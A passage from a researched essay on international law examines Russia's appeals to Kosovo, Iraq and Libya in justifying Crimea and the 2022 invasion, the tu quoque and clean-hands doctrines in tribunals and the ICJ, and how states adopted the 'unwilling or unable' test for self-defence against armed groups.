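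But the American lawyers had also told the Court that the position might differ when a declaration was combined with acts that themselves broke international law, and had given Southern Rhodesia as an example. Putin used their general statement without this qualification, much as he had used the Court's.

Marxsen is harder on the West. In dekoder he calls the recognition of Kosovo an unlawful intervention in Serbia's affairs, and says that the West's claim that Kosovo was an exceptional case made it easier for Russia to defend a flagrant breach. This plausibly explains Russia's excuse, but it is a weaker explanation of why Russia acted. Much of Putin's speech concerned Crimea's place in Russian history, the Black Sea Fleet and NATO's expansion, which would have mattered to him without Kosovo.

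Russians who defended the intervention in Crimea also tended to compare what states had done rather than argue about doctrine. Samuel Charap, a Russia specialist who had just been to Moscow, told Baker in *No State Has Been Consistent in Application of Secession* that people there kept citing Kosovo. He summed up their message as "You guys do the same thing".

### What Russia had told the Court about Kosovo

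Five years earlier, Russia had argued the opposite. In its written statement to the Court, the Russian Federation (2009) said that Kosovo's declaration violated both general international law and the Security Council resolution under which the UN governed the province. It accepted that a people might have a right to secede outside the colonial context, but wanted to limit this to "truly extreme circumstances, such as an outright armed attack by the parent State" that threatened the people's existence. It argued that the Kosovo Albanians did not qualify, because the situation in 2008 was incomparably better than in 1999 and Serbia no longer threatened them with oppression.

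Crimea fails this test more clearly than Kosovo does. Ukraine had not attacked Crimea, and nothing threatened the existence of its Russian population. Russia had also written that a people must exercise self-determination by free choice, "without outside interference", but Russian troops controlled Crimea when it voted.

Russia initially read the advisory opinion correctly. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Slams Kosovo Ruling*, the foreign ministry stressed that the judges had assessed only the declaration, not any right to secede, so the opinion provided no legal basis for Kosovo's independence. Less than four years later, Putin presented the same opinion as approval of unilateral separation.

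Russia had argued in court that international law prohibited Kosovo's declaration of independence. The judges disagreed, and Russia was entitled to change its position and rely on their answer, but only on what they had decided. Russia also continued to refuse to recognise Kosovo, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Crimea had merely done "exactly" what Kosovo did.

### Iraq, Libya and Syria

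The parallel with Kosovo's independence at least looked like a legal argument, but Russia used the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 differently. In the 2014 speech, Putin complained that Western countries preferred "the rule of the gun" to international law. He cited the missile attacks on Belgrade, made without a Security Council resolution, and then Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya. In Libya, he said, Western countries had bombed instead of only enforcing a no-fly zone. He presented these as violations and did not claim that they gave Russia any right.

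Many international lawyers would accept much of Russia's list of Western violations. In dekoder, Marxsen considers it indisputable that the United States and its allies have broken international law, and cites the 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia and the invasion of Iraq. He also sees merit in the complaint about Libya, where the NATO-led coalition exceeded the UN Security Council's 2011 authorisation of military action by helping to overthrow the government. He does not think this record could in any way justify what Russia did in Crimea.

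The accusations took up much more of the speech Putin broadcast on 24 February 2022, as the full invasion of Ukraine began. He started with Belgrade again, and complained that Western officials avoided the subject of international law and preferred to talk about special circumstances. He accused Western states of destroying Libya by distorting the Council's resolutions, and of committing aggression in Syria by fighting there without the consent of its government or the Council. He gave most attention to Iraq, which the United States had invaded on false claims about weapons of mass destruction, and said the invasion had no legal grounds.

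Putin gave up any use of the invasion of Iraq as a legal precedent by calling it illegal. Citing the invasion could still help him politically by making American criticism look hypocritical, especially in countries that had opposed the war.

The list of wars also supported Putin's claim that Russia was in danger. If the United States had attacked other countries on false pretexts, his listeners could infer that it might one day attack Russia. From Iraq, he moved on to NATO's expansion, which he called a matter of life and death for Russia. He said that a clash with hostile forces in Ukraine was only a matter of time, and that Ukraine wanted nuclear weapons. This was a case for preventive war, and it resembled the American case for invading Iraq, which he had just condemned and which also cited alleged weapons.

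### The self-defence claim of 24 February 2022

Russia's formal legal claim was much more conventional. Near the end of the speech, Putin said he was acting under Article 51 of the UN Charter and under treaties with Donetsk and Luhansk, two regions of eastern Ukraine where Russian-backed separatists had been fighting since 2014. The same day, Russia's ambassador to the UN, Vasily Nebenzya, sent the Security Council an Article 51 report, which was a short covering letter with the speech attached. The complaints about Iraq, Libya and Syria therefore reached the Council in the same document as the claim of self-defence.

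Russia's legal justification for the invasion can still be distinguished from its references to the American record. Two days after the invasion began, Ukraine sued Russia at the International Court of Justice, arguing that Russia had falsely accused it of genocide to justify the war. Russia stayed away from the hearing but wrote to the judges that its operation rested on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter and on customary international law. It did not include the American record in that legal basis, and it said Putin's mention of genocide had not been an appeal to the Genocide Convention. On 16 March the judges ordered Russia, by thirteen votes to two, to suspend the operation.

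Russia's self-defence claim had two versions, and neither was convincing. The first was that Russia was defending itself, but Ukraine had not attacked it, and Ukraine's possible future NATO membership was not an armed attack. The second was that Russia was defending Donetsk and Luhansk at their request. Article 51 allows collective self-defence of states, and Russia had recognised the two regions as states only on 21 February, three days before the invasion. Georgia's breakaway regions had raised the same difficulty in 2008. Even if Donetsk and Luhansk had been states, defending them could hardly have required an advance on Kyiv, several hundred kilometres away.

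The second version again relied on Kosovo's independence. In April 2022 Putin told the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, that he had read the Court's documents on Kosovo. He argued that a territory did not need its central government's permission to declare independence, so Donetsk and Luhansk could do the same and Russia could recognise and help them. This repeats the mistake in the argument about Crimea, because the judges had not said that a declaration creates a state, and only a state can ask for help under Article 51.

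The parallel with the 1999 war is weaker. Putin said the purpose of the invasion was to protect people who had suffered eight years of genocide by Kyiv, which recalls NATO's humanitarian case for bombing Yugoslavia. But Russia had always rejected that case, and it did not claim a right of humanitarian intervention in its letter to the Court.

In September 2022 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told the UN General Assembly that the United States had waged wars of aggression against Yugoslavia, Iraq and Libya on far-fetched pretexts. He challenged his audience to name one country where life had improved after American intervention. He was again accusing the United States rather than claiming that its wars gave Russia a right to act. On 30 September Russia annexed Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia after holding referendums under occupation. It had recognised Kherson and Zaporizhzhia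 as independent only the day before, repeating the sequence of recognition and annexation it had used in Crimea.

Putin's speech that day relied on self-determination. He said that the West had trampled on the inviolability of borders and now decided who deserved self-determination. He also said that the United States had created a precedent by using nuclear weapons against Japan. He drew no legal conclusion from this, and after months of Russian nuclear warnings it sounded more like a threat than a legal argument.

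### How other states voted

On 27 March 2014 the UN General Assembly declared the Crimean referendum invalid and called on states not to recognise any change in Crimea's status. A hundred members voted for the resolution, Russia and ten others voted against it, and 58 abstained. In March 2022, 141 members voted to deplore the invasion, and on 12 October, 143 voted to reject the annexation of the four regions. Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria voted against the October resolution, and 35 members abstained.

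China and India abstained all three times, but neither has recognised Crimea as Russian, so their abstentions are not evidence that they accepted Russia's legal case. The larger majorities in 2022 don't show that Russia's argument had become less persuasive either, since a full-scale invasion was much harder to excuse than the nearly bloodless seizure of Crimea.

Recognition is a stricter test of whether governments believed Russia's comparison with Kosovo, since any that did should have been willing to recognise Donetsk and Luhansk as states. In 2022, Syria and North Korea were the only UN members to join Russia in doing so, whereas about a hundred members have recognised Kosovo.

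Serbia had more reason than any other country to resent the 1999 bombing and the 2008 recognition of Kosovo, and it is one of Russia's few friends in Europe. It did not take part in the 2014 vote, but it voted against Russia in March and October 2022. If Serbia had accepted Kosovo as a precedent for Donetsk leaving Ukraine, it would also have had to accept that Kosovo had been free to leave Serbia.

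## Tu quoque and unclean hands as answers to an accusation

When Putin defended his invasion of Ukraine, he brought up the American invasion of Iraq, which he called illegal. Answering an accusation by saying that the accuser has done the same is what philosophers call tu quoque, Latin for "you too", and journalists call whataboutism. Under the closely related legal doctrine of clean hands, a court would turn away a state that complains of a wrong after committing a related one.

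### What the reply proves

In the earlier example, State A bombed a factory in State B, and State C later bombed one in State D. Suppose A now accuses C of violating the UN Charter, and C answers, "You did the same." Even if the two strikes were alike in every way that matters, this does not show that C's strike was lawful, because both may have been unlawful. The comparison can even hurt C, because if C presents A's strike as an outrage, it implies that its own strike was one too.

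The reply can show that A condemns C for something A excuses in itself or its friends. That is a good reason to distrust A's motives, and perhaps its account of the facts, but not its reading of the law. The reply also fails against accusers with a better record. Mexico opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and voted to deplore the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so Russia could hardly answer Mexico by pointing to Iraq.

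C's reply has legal force only if it shows that A once read the law differently. To show this, C needs A's statements about its own strike more than the strike itself. If A said then that states may destroy such factories, its statement is some evidence of what the law allows, though it gives only one state's view, and A has to explain what has changed. Putin argued this way when he quoted American lawyers on declarations of independence. If A gave no legal reason for its strike, or called its case unique, C has much less to quote.

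The two kinds of argument are easy to confuse. In 1936 the Netherlands complained to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), that a Belgian lock was drawing water from the river Meuse in breach of a treaty. The Netherlands had built a lock that worked in a similar way, and the judges found it hard to accept the complaint after the Dutch had set that example. Toh (2024), in *Did the ICJ Wash its Hands out of the Controversies*, cites the case as an early allusion to clean hands. But the judges also held that the Belgian lock did not break the treaty. The Dutch lock can therefore serve as evidence of how the Netherlands had understood the treaty, which is an ordinary legal argument that needs no special doctrine.

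Estoppel is a stricter way of holding a state to its earlier position. Suppose a government clearly tells its neighbour that it accepts a boundary, and the neighbour relies on this and builds a port on its side. The government cannot then claim the land under the port. Tu quoque requires no such statement or reliance. It concerns what the accuser did, so a state can use it even against a government that has always admitted its own act was wrong.

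C would struggle to prove estoppel. It would have to show that A had clearly accepted such strikes as lawful, and that C had relied on this when it bombed D's factory. Even then, only A would lose the right to complain. D could still complain, because it never accepted such strikes as lawful and the ban on force exists to protect it.

### Two war crimes trials

The argument's best-known success came at Nuremberg, in the trial of Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and later its navy. The judges found that his orders violated a 1936 protocol that required a submarine commander who could not rescue a merchant ship's crew to let the ship pass. But his lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, had obtained written answers from the American admiral Chester Nimitz, who confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from the day it entered the war. The British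 Admiralty had also announced in May 1940 that its forces would sink all vessels in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway.

In view of this evidence, the judges wrote that they had not assessed Dönitz's sentence "on the ground of his breaches" of the law of submarine warfare, according to the text reproduced by PHDN, a French history website. They sentenced him to ten years on other grounds. The Allied record probably spared him a heavier sentence, but he was still guilty of the breaches.

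Kranzbühler had argued that the American navy acted lawfully, not that it had committed a crime, and that its conduct showed how the Allies themselves understood the law. This could have led to an acquittal because it was an argument about what the law was, but the judges held that the protocol was explicit and that Dönitz had broken it.

In 2000 the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) rejected a tu quoque defence in the trial of six Bosnian Croats for the attack on Ahmići, a Bosnian Muslim village, on 16 April 1993. The defence argued that Muslim forces had carried out similar attacks on Croats. In the ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Zoran Kupreskic* (2000), the judges called this defence fallacious and inapplicable, and found no precedent for it. They reasoned that the law of armed conflict protects people and that most of its obligations are "not based on reciprocity", so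 the villagers kept their protection whatever Muslim soldiers had done elsewhere. The presiding judge was Antonio Cassese, who had asked a year earlier what would restrain other states after NATO's war over Kosovo.

That reasoning concerns how armies fight. States owe the ban on going to war to all other states, not only to the victim, which weakens the argument that reciprocity should matter more there because the ban looks more like a bargain between governments. Under *Nicaragua*, one state's failure to apply any rule of customary law does not justify another's.

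### Clean hands between states

The UN's International Law Commission did not list the accuser's unclean hands as an excuse either. Its 2001 articles on state responsibility recognise six circumstances that excuse a breach: consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure (an irresistible or unforeseen event), distress and necessity. Countermeasures come closest to an unclean hands defence, because they let an injured state withhold something it owes to the state that wronged it, but they may not involve force. The ICJ opinion *Separate Opinion of Judge Iwasawa* (2024) recounts that the commission also left clean hands out of its 2006 articles on diplomatic protection, under which a state takes up the claim of an injured citizen.

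States have kept raising the unclean hands doctrine in court. In *Nicaragua*, the American judge, Stephen Schwebel, argued in dissent that Nicaragua had unclean hands because it had supported rebels in El Salvador and misled the Court about it, but the majority still ruled against the United States.

The United States used the argument again after Iran sued it in 2016 under a 1955 treaty of friendship. American courts had ruled that about $2 billion in frozen Iranian assets should go to people harmed by attacks linked to Iran, including one in Lebanon in 1983. The United States argued that Iran's support for terrorism barred its claim. In 2019 the International Court of Justice ruled that even if Iran's conduct "was not beyond reproach", that would not be enough by itself to make the case inadmissible. It took the same view that year in *Jadhav*, India's case against Pakistan.

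American lawyers then raised clean hands as a defence on the merits (the substance of the case). Corder reported in *US urges UN court to toss out Iranian frozen assets case* that they urged the Court to apply the principle for the first time. In *Certain Iranian Assets* (2023), the ICJ replied that it had never held clean hands to be part of customary law or a general principle of law.

The judges also tested the argument by a standard the United States accepted, that an applicant's misconduct must have some connection with its claim. They found too little connection between the terrorism the United States attributed to Iran and the treaty rights Iran was asserting. They found that the United States had violated the treaty, but dismissed the claims about Iran's central bank for lack of jurisdiction.

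By testing these conditions at all, the judges seemed to allow that a stronger clean hands argument might succeed. Tulsyan (2023), in *Resurrecting the Clean Hands Doctrine and Mapping its History at the ICJ*, thought they had revived the doctrine. Ten months later, they ruled on a clean hands argument from Russia.

Ukraine sued Russia in 2017 under two treaties, on terrorist financing and racial discrimination. Russia replied that Ukraine called attacks in the Donbas terrorism but had itself used heavy weapons against civilians, which it did not call terrorism. On 31 January 2024 the International Court of Justice held, with little explanation, that the clean hands doctrine "cannot be applied" between states once the Court has jurisdiction and the claim is admissible.

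*Separate opinion, partly concurring and partly dissenting of Judge ad hoc Tuzmukhamedov* (2024) concludes that Russia had met the conditions for the unclean hands doctrine. Russia had appointed Tuzmukhamedov for this case, as a party may when no judge of its nationality is on the bench. According to Toh, he complained that the majority had "destroyed" the doctrine without giving concrete reasons.

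Lawyers disagree about how much the judgment settled. Kowalczewska and Pauli (2024), in *Comments on the ICJ Judgment on Application of the International Convention*, call it an important precedent against the unclean hands defence. Toh thinks it leaves the question open, because refusing to recognise a doctrine is not the same as rejecting it, and because the judges did not say when a state should raise it. But the doctrine has little room left, since unclean hands cannot by themselves make a case inadmissible after *Jadhav* and are no defence on the merits after the 2024 judgment. Even Toh does not expect the Court to apply the doctrine soon.

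Some tribunals that hear foreign investors' claims against governments accept the unclean hands doctrine. Toh explains that investors can sue governments under investment treaties but governments can seldom sue investors, so the doctrine helps restore the balance. States, by contrast, can usually sue each other under the treaties they share.

Shrivastava and Lakra (2022), in *Strolling by the River Meuse*, object that states generally invoke the clean hands doctrine to escape responsibility. If courts applied it to the ban on force, a country that had once invaded its neighbour might have no legal remedy if the neighbour later invaded it. Toh points out that judges can instead consider a claimant's own misconduct when setting compensation. This resembles what the Nuremberg judges did, because the accuser's record affects the consequences of the breach but not whether one occurred.

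Russia did not need the defence for most of the case. The judges found that it had failed to investigate alleged financing of terrorism, had breached the discrimination treaty in its handling of Ukrainian-language schooling in Crimea, and had disobeyed their interim order in two respects. They rejected Ukraine's other claims (ICJ, *The Court delivers its Judgment in the case*, 2024). Kowalczewska and Pauli count four violations out of nineteen charges.

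### What the reply does to public opinion

A government that compares itself with its accuser wants third states to stay out of the quarrel and the accuser's own citizens to become less willing to punish it. It is seldom addressing a judge. American governments have taken the possible effect on their own citizens seriously. In 1985 the Reagan administration funded a conference in Washington to refute Soviet comparisons between the American invasion of Grenada and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. After Russia seized Crimea, President Obama gave a speech in Brussels to answer comparisons with Kosovo and Iraq.

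The political scientists Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin cite both episodes in a 2024 *International Organization* article that tests whether such comparisons work. In August and September 2021 they surveyed 2,452 American adults online. Each respondent read two invented stories set in 2027. In one, a country abused refugees in detention centres. In the other, it secretly gave $60 million to a candidate in a French presidential election. In both, the American government condemned the country and promised or threatened to punish it.

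Chow and Levin randomly varied which country was accused (Russia, Turkey or Germany) and whether it declined to comment, denied the charge or accused the United States of double standards. The accusation of double standards cited either a recent or an old American misdeed of the same kind, or an unrelated one (the torture of terrorism suspects). The story added that independent fact-checkers had confirmed the American misdeed. The table compares each version with the one in which the country declined to comment.

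| American misdeed cited | Approval of the American response | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Recent and similar | down 18 points | down 10 points |
| Old and similar | down 13 points | down 9 points |
| Unrelated | down 7 points | no significant change |

To Chow and Levin's surprise, it mattered little which country made the comparison. Approval fell by 21 points when Russia made it and by 22 when Germany did. The drop looked smaller for Turkey, but only in the refugee story, perhaps because respondents already knew of Turkey's part in the Syrian refugee crisis.

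The main damage was to American credibility. Chow and Levin attribute nearly a third of the lost approval to respondents no longer believing that the criticism reflected a genuine commitment to democracy or human rights, and only about 5 per cent to respondents deciding that the two countries were morally equivalent.

In January 2022 Chow and Levin surveyed another 3,200 American adults and added replies from the American government to the stories. In the election story, approval stayed about as low as when the government said nothing, whether it dismissed the comparison as a distraction, said that it had since reformed, or said that it had meddled in elections to promote democracy. In the refugee story, dismissing the comparison also failed, but describing America's wider record of helping refugees reduced the loss of approval by 8 points, and admitting fault while pointing to improvements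 already made reduced it by 11.

These are large effects for a few sentences, but the design favored the accused country. Fact-checkers vouched for every comparison, whereas a real accuser would dispute the likeness, as Western governments did over Kosovo. Neither story involved an invasion or a bombing. Chow and Levin also asked whether respondents approved of the American response, not of what the other country had done, so the results show that the accuser lost standing but don't show whether the act became more acceptable.

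The surveys covered only Americans, so the results don't show how the publics of third countries react. A ten-point fall in support for sanctions also doesn't necessarily change policy. Russia invaded Ukraine a month after the second survey, and the United States and its allies imposed heavy sanctions despite Putin's complaints about Iraq.

### Selective enforcement

Some people defend the comparison as more than a distraction. Within days of the invasion of Ukraine, the American journalist Wright (2022) wrote in *In Defense of Whataboutism* that this was the second time in two decades that a massive illegal invasion had outraged him, the first being the invasion of Iraq. He wanted people to be free to raise uncomfortable questions even in wartime. The Hong Kong columnist Lo, in *Hats off to ‘whataboutism’ for exposing Western hypocrisy*, grants that pointing to a critic's conduct may be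 self-serving but thinks it often provides needed context.

Many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America argue that selective enforcement damages a rule more than a breach does. Customary law gives this argument some support. Under *Nicaragua*, a rule survives violations as long as states generally treat them as violations. If powerful states excuse a breach because a friendly state committed it, they create evidence that the rule has an exception, or that they never took it seriously. Governments that see a rule enforced only against the enemies of powerful states may also stop defending it, which would hurt weak states most because they have little else to protect them.

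It is much harder to show that selectivity does more damage than the breaches themselves. States have never enforced the ban on force evenly, since five of them can veto any action by the Security Council, yet large majorities in the General Assembly still condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Partial enforcement can also be worth having. After Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, the Council authorised a war to drive Iraq out, which it had not done for other occupied territories. Kuwait was still better off than if the Council had helped no one.

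The argument also does not help a state excuse itself. If uneven enforcement is the problem, the remedy is to hold A to account as well, and letting C off would only add another unpunished breach. Kenya's ambassador to the UN, Martin Kimani, made the comparison more consistently on 21 February 2022. He criticised Russia for recognising Donetsk and Luhansk, and in the same speech condemned other powerful states, including members of the Security Council, for breaching international law. Nine days later Kenya voted to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

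## How other states took up American claims of self-defence against armed groups

Al-Qaeda planned the attacks of 11 September 2001 from Afghanistan, whose Taliban government sheltered the group but had not sent it to attack the United States. Under *Nicaragua*, a state can commit an armed attack by sending armed bands across a border, but not merely by giving them weapons or logistical support. The United States came to argue more broadly that a state may use force in self-defence against an armed group in another country even if that country's government did not send the group.

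The United States reached this position in stages. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council recognised the right of self-defence in resolutions 1368 and 1373, without saying that a state had carried out the attacks. When the United States and Britain reported their war in Afghanistan to the Council, they stressed the Taliban's support for al-Qaeda, according to *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors* (Brunnée and Toope, 2018). That kept them fairly close to the older rule. In October 2006 John Bellinger, then the State Department's legal adviser, defended the war with what lawyers now call the unwilling or unable test, under which a state may strike an armed group abroad if the host state will not or cannot stop it. The United States formally presented the test to the Council in September 2014, when it began bombing the Islamic State group in Syria without the Syrian government's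 consent.

The test depends on two claims. The first is that an armed group can commit an "armed attack" by itself, which the wording of Article 51 allows because it does not say who must carry out the attack. The second is that the victim may then use force on the territory of a state that has attacked nobody. Christian Tams, in a chapter of *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors* (O'Connell, Tams and Tladi, 2019), explains that this needs its own justification because the ban on force protects states from one another. Whatever the group has done, the striking state must show why it may violate the host state's territory. This is hardest to show when the host government is willing to act but too weak, because it may have done nothing wrong.

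### Claims before 2001

The United States was not the first state to argue that it could use force against an armed group abroad because the host state was unable or unwilling to control it. In 1958 France defended its raids on Algerian rebels in Tunisia by telling the Security Council that Tunisia was neither able nor inclined to keep order on the border. Israel made the argument more explicitly in March 1978, when its ambassador defended an attack in Lebanon by quoting a legal text about authorities who were "either unable or unwilling to control and restrain" armed bands. The Council often condemned Israel in these years, and in 1985 it called an Israeli raid on the Palestine Liberation Organization's headquarters in Tunisia an act of armed aggression. But Tams finds that governments objected mainly to Israel's occupation of Arab land or to excessive force, and hardly ever discussed whether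 a state could defend itself against an armed group.

In July 1995 an American spokesman defended Turkish attacks on the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) in northern Iraq by saying that a country could use force if its neighbour was "unwilling or unable to prevent the use of its territory for such attacks". Turkey's foreign minister used the same words a year later in a letter to the United Nations, and the United States used them again in its 2014 letter on Syria. All three statements appear in a survey by Chachko and Deeks (2016), *Which States Support the 'Unwilling and Unable' Test?*. Turkey had been raiding PKK bases in Iraq since the early 1980s, so at most it took a justification for the raids from the United States. Israel's ambassador had already used very similar words in 1981.

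Iran had also struck an exiled opposition group, the Mujahedeen-e-Khalq, in Iraq during the 1990s. In July 1996 it told the Council that Iraq could not exercise effective control over the north of its territory.

### Russia, Turkey and Kenya

In 2002 Russia wanted to pursue Chechen fighters in the Pankisi Gorge, a valley in Georgia. Its foreign ministry said on 31 July that the Georgian authorities were unable to restore order there and did not really wish to. On 11 September, the first anniversary of the attacks on the United States, Putin complained of places outside government control where the authorities were "unable or unwilling to counteract the terrorist threat", and named the gorge as one. Stahn (2025), in *Save in the Common Interest*, dates the Russian claim to 2007 and writes that Russia also accused Georgia of ignoring its duties under resolution 1373.

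The date and vocabulary suggest that Putin wanted listeners to connect Chechnya with the American campaign. Russia did not keep to this position. In September 2014 its foreign ministry said that American strikes in Syria without Syria's consent or a Security Council decision would be "an act of aggression". Chinkin and Kaldor (2017), in *Self-Defence as a Justification for War*, find it striking that powerful non-liberal states echo the elastic claims of liberal democracies. Here it is less clear who echoed whom, since Putin used the phrase four years before Bellinger's speech.

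Turkey continued to use the argument. In July 2015 it told the Council that Syria was "neither capable of nor willing to" prevent threats from its territory. In 2024 it justified operations in Iraq by saying that terrorist groups were exploiting a "vacuum of authority" there (Nessa, Kleczkowska and colleagues, 2024, *Digest of state practice*). Iraq complained of 1,438 Turkish violations of its airspace and territory in the first three months of that year.

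Kenya is a weaker example. It sent troops into Somalia in October 2011 to fight al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group, and Stahn lists the operation as self-defence. But Kenya also told the Council it was acting in consultation with Somalia's transitional government, and a state that has the host government's consent does not need the unwilling or unable test. Stahn also includes Egypt's 2015 strikes in Libya, although Egypt told the Council it was responding to requests from the Libyan government.

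Stahn says these states, and others including Colombia, relied on the response to 11 September as a precedent. Most of the statements Chachko and Deeks quote do not go that far; in them, governments talk about attacks on their own people and a neighbour's failure to stop them. Israel, Turkey and Iran had all made similar arguments before 2001.

### Iran, Pakistan and India

On 16 January 2024 Iran reported missile strikes in Iraq and Syria to the Security Council as self-defence under Article 51. It said it was responding to a bombing in the Iranian city of Kerman for which Islamic State had claimed responsibility. Iraq called the strike on its city of Erbil an act of aggression, and the Arab League rejected Iran's justifications. A week later the United States bombed militias in Iraq that it linked to Iran, also invoking Article 51. Iran then told the Council that the American notification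 had no legal foundation. It had taken the same position in 2014, when President Hassan Rouhani said that force in Syria required either Syria's consent or a UN mandate.

Iran also fired missiles at Jaish al-Adl, a Sunni armed group, in Pakistan on 16 January, killing two children. Iran said it was responding proportionately to an imminent terrorist threat. Pakistan called the attack unprovoked and soon struck Baloch separatists inside Iran, killing nine people. Pakistan was doing to Iran what Iran had just done to it, and needed no American example. The two governments agreed to calm the situation on 19 January. Two months later, after militants killed seven of its soldiers, Pakistan attacked the Pakistani Taliban in Afghanistan. The Afghan authorities said the attack killed eight women and children.

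India has made similar complaints about Pakistan without formally adopting the test. In September 2016, after an attack on an army base at Uri, it announced raids on militants' "launch pads" across the Line of Control in Kashmir. The army presented these as a way to stop infiltrators and gave no developed legal argument. In February 2019, after a suicide bombing in Kashmir, Indian aircraft attacked a camp of the group Jaish-e-Mohammad at Balakot in Pakistan. India's foreign secretary said that Pakistan had taken "no concrete actions to dismantle the infrastructure of terrorism on its soil", but called the airstrike a "non-military preemptive action". In May 2025 India struck nine sites after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Kashmir. It again complained that Pakistan had not acted, and claimed a right to respond to such attacks and to pre-empt and deter more of them.

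Politicians have cited American conduct more readily than government lawyers have. After India's airstrike on Balakot, its finance minister, Arun Jaitley, recalled the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan and asked why India could not do the same. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, also used the raid as a political precedent after Israel attacked Hamas leaders in Qatar in September 2025.

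Other states have said nothing to justify their strikes, which therefore have little value as legal precedent. Chachko and Deeks found no legal justification from Israel for its reported strikes on Hezbollah in Syria between 2013 and 2016, or for several reported attacks in Sudan. Egypt and the United Arab Emirates did not acknowledge reported strikes on Libyan militias in 2014. Iran attacked Kurdish fighters in Iraq in 2007, 2009 and 2011 without notifying the UN Security Council.

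### The letters over Syria

Allies that joined the campaign in Syria adopted the American claim most directly. In September 2014, the United States wrote that states "must be able to defend themselves" when the government of the country where a threat is located is unwilling or unable to prevent attacks. Canada and Australia sent letters in March and September 2015, respectively, that copied the structure of this sentence and much of its wording.

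Other allies were more careful. France's letter cited Article 51 but not the "unwilling or unable" test. Prime Minister David Cameron told Parliament that Syria was "unwilling and/or unable" to act against Islamic State, but Britain's three letters to the Security Council left the phrase out. Denmark and Norway wrote that they were defending Iraq, which had asked for help.

In November 2015, after Islamic State killed 130 people in Paris, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2249, which called on states to take "all necessary measures, in compliance with international law" in the territory the group held. The resolution did not authorise force or endorse any state's claim of self-defence. Germany and Belgium used it to make a narrower argument. They argued that Islamic State had occupied part of Syria, that the Syrian government did not effectively control it, and that states the group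 had attacked could therefore defend themselves there. That argument would not justify a strike on a small cell in a country whose government controls its own territory.

Syria replied that its opponents were distorting the Charter. The allies' letters clearly show that the allies took up the American position. They are weaker evidence of what the allies would accept from an adversary, because each ally needed a justification for an operation it was joining.

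### Counting the supporters

Chachko and Deeks published their survey in October 2016 and have updated it since. They sort states into those that explicitly invoked the test, those that gave a similar justification, and those that used force without making their legal view clear. They put states that reject the test in a separate list.

| Position on the test | October 2016 | Updated | States in the updated list |
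|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit support | 10 | 10 | United States, Britain, Germany, Netherlands, Czech Republic, Canada, Australia, Russia, Turkey, Israel |
| Implicit support | 3 | 3 | Belgium, Iran, South Africa |
| Ambiguous | 9 | 10 | France, Denmark, Norway, Portugal, Colombia, Uganda, Rwanda, Ethiopia, India, and one entry for ten Arab states |
| Objection | 4 | 6 | Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador, Cuba, Brazil, Mexico |

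Chachko and Deeks classify each state by the closest it ever came to accepting the test, which tends to raise the count of supporters. Russia therefore counts as an explicit supporter despite what it said in 2014. They classify South Africa on the basis of raids by its apartheid government. They also list the Czech defence ministry as an explicit supporter, though it said it was "not sure" whether the test was part of customary law.

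In their recount, Brunnée and Toope found only five supporters: the United States, Israel, Australia, Turkey and, more ambiguously, Britain. They removed Germany and Belgium because those states had made a narrower argument, and treated Canada as uncertain because a new government had ended its air strikes. Removing Canada is harder to defend, since a government can stop bombing for political reasons without changing its view of the law.

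They also found supporters of the test citing one another in a circle. In January 2017 Britain's attorney general said that a number of states had confirmed the test, citing the survey by Chachko and Deeks. That survey had counted Britain among those states because of Cameron's statements.

Stahn's more recent list has nine states that accept both halves of the test: Australia, Azerbaijan, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, the Netherlands, Turkey, Britain and the United States. Austria and Norway accept it at least where the host state has lost control. He lists Brazil, Mexico, Ecuador, Venezuela, Cuba and Sri Lanka as opposed, and notes that China wants counter-terrorist operations abroad to have the host state's consent. The three counts use different criteria, so they can't show a trend, but none comes near a majority of UN members.

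### Whether the law has changed

Brunnée and Toope conclude that powerful states have tried to change the law and failed. They note that few states support the change, that most governments have stayed silent, and that the 120-member Non-Aligned Movement said in 2016 that Article 51 is "restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted". They also object to the "unwilling or unable" test itself, because a claim that a government is "unable" to act is hard to check, and because a weak but willing government must either consent to foreign strikes or suffer them anyway. Supporters have applied the test only to poorer countries, and Brunnée and Toope ask whether France could have used it to justify strikes in Belgium after the Paris attacks, since some of the planners had been based there.

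Tams sees a gradual but real change in the record. He counts about twenty-five states that have used or firmly asserted a right of self-defence against armed groups whose attacks could not be attributed to another state under the traditional rules. He finds that since the Cold War, international bodies have firmly condemned only two of these operations in widely supported resolutions: Rwanda's in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Colombia's 2008 raid in Ecuador. When Israel fought Hezbollah in Lebanon in 2006, most speakers in two Security Council debates, including Russia, Brazil, Argentina and Ghana, accepted in principle that it could defend itself, though many thought its force excessive. The Council had been far more hostile to Israel in 1985.

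Much of this disagreement comes from counting different things. Tams asks whether an armed group's attack can trigger self-defence. Brunnée and Toope agree that many more states now accept that it can, but deny that states have accepted a host state's inability or unwillingness to stop the group as enough to justify force on its territory. Speakers who supported Israel's right to respond to Hezbollah did not necessarily endorse that test. Tams also grants that states' silence about lesser-known operations, such as Tajikistan's in Afghanistan, does not necessarily amount to acquiescence.

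The International Court of Justice has not settled whether states may defend themselves against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. In 2005 it rejected Uganda's claim of self-defence for its operations in Congo but declined to answer that question, though two of its judges would have accepted that states have this right.

Newer evidence makes even the more modest change look less secure. In early 2024 the African Union adopted a common position on international law in cyberspace, stating that self-defence is available "solely if an armed attack is attributable to a State". Although the document concerns cyber operations, this sentence states a general rule. The union's 55 members include Kenya, Ethiopia, Rwanda, Uganda and Egypt, all of which have reportedly used force against armed groups across a border. The position carries weight because these states endorsed a rule that would limit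 them, though it would carry more if they followed it.

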